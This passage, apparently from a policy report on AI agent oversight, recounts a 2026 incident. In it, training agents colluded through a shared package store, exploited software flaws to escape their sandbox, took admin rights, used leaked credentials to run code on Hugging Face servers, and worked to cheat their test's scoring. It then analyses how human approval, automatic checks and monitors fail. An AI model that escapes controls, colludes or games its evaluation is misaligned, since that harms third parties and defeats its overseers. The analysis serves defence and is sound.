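In May, during training, agents had begun using the shared credential to leave notes for one another in the store. The credential let them write there, so they did not need to break in. Agents later exploited flaws in the store's software, first to reach the internet and then to gain administrator rights over the store. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of request that agents could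 make. The tests resumed on 7 July.

These changes were in effect an unplanned test of narrower permissions, and they failed the next day. On 8 July, agents were again leaving messages, this time in folder names, and had found another way to reach the internet. They then collected passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Using these credentials and further software flaws, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

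The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the incident with METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

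Narrower permissions might have helped at the start. An agent that installs software needs to read from a package store but not write to it. Parisel's theory would also have drawn attention to the store, because agents that can all read from and write to one place can use it to pass information to each other. The credentials that the Hugging Face users had exposed allowed changes as well as reading.

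But after the first weeks, the agents were using access that no one had given them, which they got by exploiting flaws in the software that was supposed to enforce the limits. The software's developer did not know about some of these flaws. OpenAI concluded that the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient" because the agents could reach and exploit shared services.

OpenAI has since removed the package store from that research environment and is restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations. Risky work now has to run in a stronger type of sandbox, behind two separate layers of network controls. The company also stopped training and running the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in.

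### What permission limits prevent, reduce and miss

The effect of narrower permissions depends on whether the agent needed the access it misused, and on whether it could get around the limit.

| How the agent causes harm | Effect of narrower permissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It uses access the task never required | Prevent the harm | The deleted database and Yue's inbox |
| It uses a broad permission of which the task needs only part | Prevent much of the harm, if the system can separate the parts | AISI's open internet access |
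| It misuses a permission the task does require | Limit the size of the loss | Paying a false invoice within the payment limit |
| It influences another agent that has the access | Miss the harm, unless somebody has mapped how agents affect one another | The purchasing agent and its approver |
| It exploits a software flaw or finds someone else's credential | Miss the harm, unless another control stops it | The Hugging Face break-in |

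The calculations for the procurement agent assumed that its limits always held. Let s be the chance that a misbehaving agent gets past its limits. In the worst case, the expected loss when it misbehaves is

(1 − s) × permitted loss + s × reachable loss

The permitted loss is the most the agent can lose within its permissions, and the reachable loss is the most it could lose if it escaped them. Suppose an agent may pay up to $4,200 from an account holding $1,000,000. If the limit always holds, the loss is at most $4,200. If the agent gets past the limit 1% of the time, the expected loss is about $14,200, most of which comes from the escapes. If it gets past the limit 50% of the time, the expected loss is about $502,000, roughly half of what it would be with no limit.

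For an office assistant that has no skill at attacking software and works for a few minutes at a time, s may be close to zero. OpenAI's agents were skilled at finding flaws and could work for a very long time, and the rate at which they joined the message board rose with how much they reasoned. A strong agent may be able to break its limits as well as misuse the access they allow, so the claim that a narrowly limited agent need not be trustworthy is much safer for weak agents than for strong ones.

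An organisation can lower s by placing several controls between the agent and the damage. If an agent gets past each of two controls 10% of the time, and the controls fail independently, it gets past both 1% of the time. The controls at OpenAI were not independent. When one agent broke out of its inner sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package store, which those same controls allowed it to use.

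## Can human approval and monitoring keep pace with agents?

An agent that gets past its limits can keep causing damage until a person or a monitoring program notices. Everyone in the dispute relies on somebody noticing in time. Those who would withhold broad access still want a person to approve high-impact actions, and someone must approve each expansion of task-level permissions. Continuous authorisation cannot reduce an agent's access until a monitor reports a change. A company that grants broad access has to discover a deleted database while it still has a clean backup.

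### How often people approve what agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

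A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of all requests. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a request that people should refuse.

Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. The vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

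The testers worked in an artificial project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But in independent research, people also approved things they had reason to refuse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome. But about a third also let the assistant read private messages or permanently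 delete an old work timesheet.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. One possible reason is that Yan described every action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, whereas a programmer often sees only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

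Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who decided every case blocked 60%. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other participants. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

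Even developers who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

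Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that awareness makes anyone less careful, but it gives companies little reason to expect that warning staff will, by itself, lead to closer review.

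### From manual to automatic approval

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Blockchain News reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By the time users had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong.

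Anthropic interpreted the change as a gradual build-up of trust, but acknowledged that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests less reassuring explanations, such as fatigue, habit and pressure to deliver. The usage figures cannot show which explanation is right, because a trusting user and a tired one click the same button.

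By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files. Some of those users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check, called *auto mode*, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit the current project without this check. A separate model allows or blocks most other actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

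Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

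In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

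Auto mode is therefore a large improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but Anthropic accepts that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which actions deserve a person's decision

*Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares two guards for the same agent. One sends its reviewer five actions to approve, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other sends hundreds of mostly routine actions, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer approves a malicious one without thinking. The second guard requires more review but produces a worse result. This comparison is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

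Asking a person is worthwhile when

p × d × L > t

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the person notices, L is the loss that would remain after any recovery, and t is the cost of the person's time. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful and each decision takes $2 of staff time. If the reviewer would notice 17% of harmful actions, asking is worthwhile for losses above about $118,000. If fatigue reduces this to 5%, the threshold rises to $400,000. Every unnecessary question therefore makes the necessary ones less useful.

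The principal seldom knows p, but can sort actions by their impact and by how easily people can reverse them.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Small impact** | Edit a draft: let the agent proceed and keep a record | Send a routine message to a known contact: let the agent proceed, up to a fixed number a day |
| **Large impact** | Change the settings of a live website: check automatically and keep the old settings ready | Delete backups, publish customer records or pay a large sum to a new supplier: ask a person |

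In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers similarly wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that the approval request could show whether people could recover from the action. Small actions still need a combined limit, as the procurement agent's payments did.

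The agent should not decide which actions need approval, because the mistake that leads it to a harmful action can also keep it from asking. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. An agent following an attacker's instruction is even less likely to ask than one that is confident in a wrong choice. Software outside the model can require approval based on the amount, the recipient or the type of action, however confident the agent is. The agent may request approval for other actions too, but it should have no way to skip the required approvals.

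The person approving an action should not have to rely on the agent's description of it. Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might cause it to treat an action as already approved by the user. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results. An agent's explanations can persuade people too, so a payment request should show the amount and account number from the payment itself instead of the agent's summary.

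A refusal can also be ambiguous. When a person refuses permission, agents often look for another way to do the task, which is useful if the new way avoids sensitive data. But if someone stops an agent from emailing a confidential file, the agent might upload it to a website instead. The system has to find out whether the person objected to the method or to sharing the file at all.

### False alarms when harm is rare

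Monitoring software can examine every action without getting tired, but most of its alarms will be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results over a million actions for this monitor and for a second one with the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in its earlier tests.

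| | 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 83% caught, 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions caught | 99 | 83 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 17 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 4,000 |
| False alarms for each true one | About 101 | About 48 |

In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − h) ÷ (c × h)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. Raising c from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result. To get down to one false alarm for each true one, the developer would have to reduce f from 1% to about 0.01%.

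Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harm. The first stage of auto mode is a fast filter that missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecks what the filter flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%.

If a company had 100 agents, each taking 10,000 actions a day, the first monitor would raise about 10,100 alarms across a million daily actions. Investigating them at two minutes each would occupy 42 people working eight-hour days. Each person would see about 240 alarms a day, of which two or three would be real, and people start dismissing alarms without reading them under those conditions.

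Referring every unrequested action to a person may not be enough, because the person may still approve it. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved some actions automatically and referred the rest to a person. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them.

Sending fewer alarms to people would reduce their workload. When auto mode wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent usually just has to try again. The principal can also concentrate monitoring on the riskiest kinds of action. If 1 in 100 actions of a certain kind is harmful, the first monitor raises only about one false alarm for each true one. But a monitor limited to that kind of action would miss harm from any other.

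### Logs, delays and groups of agents

Investigating an alarm requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Large developers have the opposite problem of too much data. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that the volume had led companies to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they were testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

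Some harmful actions also look normal in a log, as the compromised procurement agent's did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that detection software typically learns what normal activity looks like, so it may miss these actions until somebody confirms an anomaly by other means.

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Google reported in October 2026 that penalizing a model's written reasoning had reduced what the model disclosed in it.

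The speed of the response matters as much as the accuracy of the alarm. A monitor that checks each action beforehand slows the agent down, whereas one that reads the logs afterwards lets the agent continue until someone responds. In the worst case,

loss before the response = actions per minute × minutes of delay × loss per action

A principal who cannot stop a misbehaving agent sooner can limit the losses by slowing it down. An agent that makes a bad $4,200 payment every minute would lose $252,000 in an hour, or $21,000 if someone stopped it within five minutes. If the payment system allowed only one payment an hour, the agent would lose $4,200 in that hour.

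Groups of agents add to the work because a monitor also has to consider how they affect one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, although not every pair will communicate. Delegation also makes monitoring harder because a parent agent's instruction looks to its sub-agent like a request from the user. A monitor that sees only the sub-agent's work might therefore assume that the user authorised the task.

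Claude Code therefore checks a task when an agent hands it to a sub-agent, while the monitor can still compare it with the user's request. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it. If the second check finds a problem, the system adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the parent agent, which has to take the warning into account.

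### The October 2026 practices for responding to incidents

Agents from several companies broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. In response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten practices for organisations to follow before, during and after such an event. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, which Johnson describes as the government's now-preferred term for AI.

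The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator has set. These may define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, and some may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A *near-miss* is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

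By this definition, an agent that disables its own monitoring to finish a task causes a control incident. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make a procurement agent pay a false invoice causes a cybersecurity incident instead. Staff may not know at first which kind they are dealing with, and may have to stop the agent before they can find out whether anybody instructed it to act as it did.

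Much of the advice concerns limits that organisations should set in advance. These include least privilege, restricted communication between agents, single-use computing environments, and a monitored network gateway with a strict list of approved destinations where possible. Organisations should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit security flaws.

Organisations should also decide beforehand how to respond to particular scenarios and build software that can carry out those responses automatically, including ways to block, contain or shut down an agent quickly. The agencies recommend running drills and having both people and AI systems test the controls before anyone relies on them.

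In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), an organisation that detects a problem collects and analyses evidence, then shuts down the unwanted activity. According to Johnson, executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should know the risks before they decide. An agent could do a great deal of damage while staff try to reach an executive, so the first emergency stop needs to work without executive approval.

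Before restarting any agents, the organisation should verify that its containment works and strengthen it. Closing the route the agents used last time may not be enough, as OpenAI found in July when its agents reached the internet by another route a day after testing resumed. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Organisations should also give outsiders a way to report problems, since the owner of a damaged system may notice the damage before the agent's operator does.

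All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

A small company that rents an agent from a developer could follow some of this advice, such as limiting the agent's access and practising how to shut it down. But it may be unable to examine the model or obtain the developer's records after an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas that need more work.
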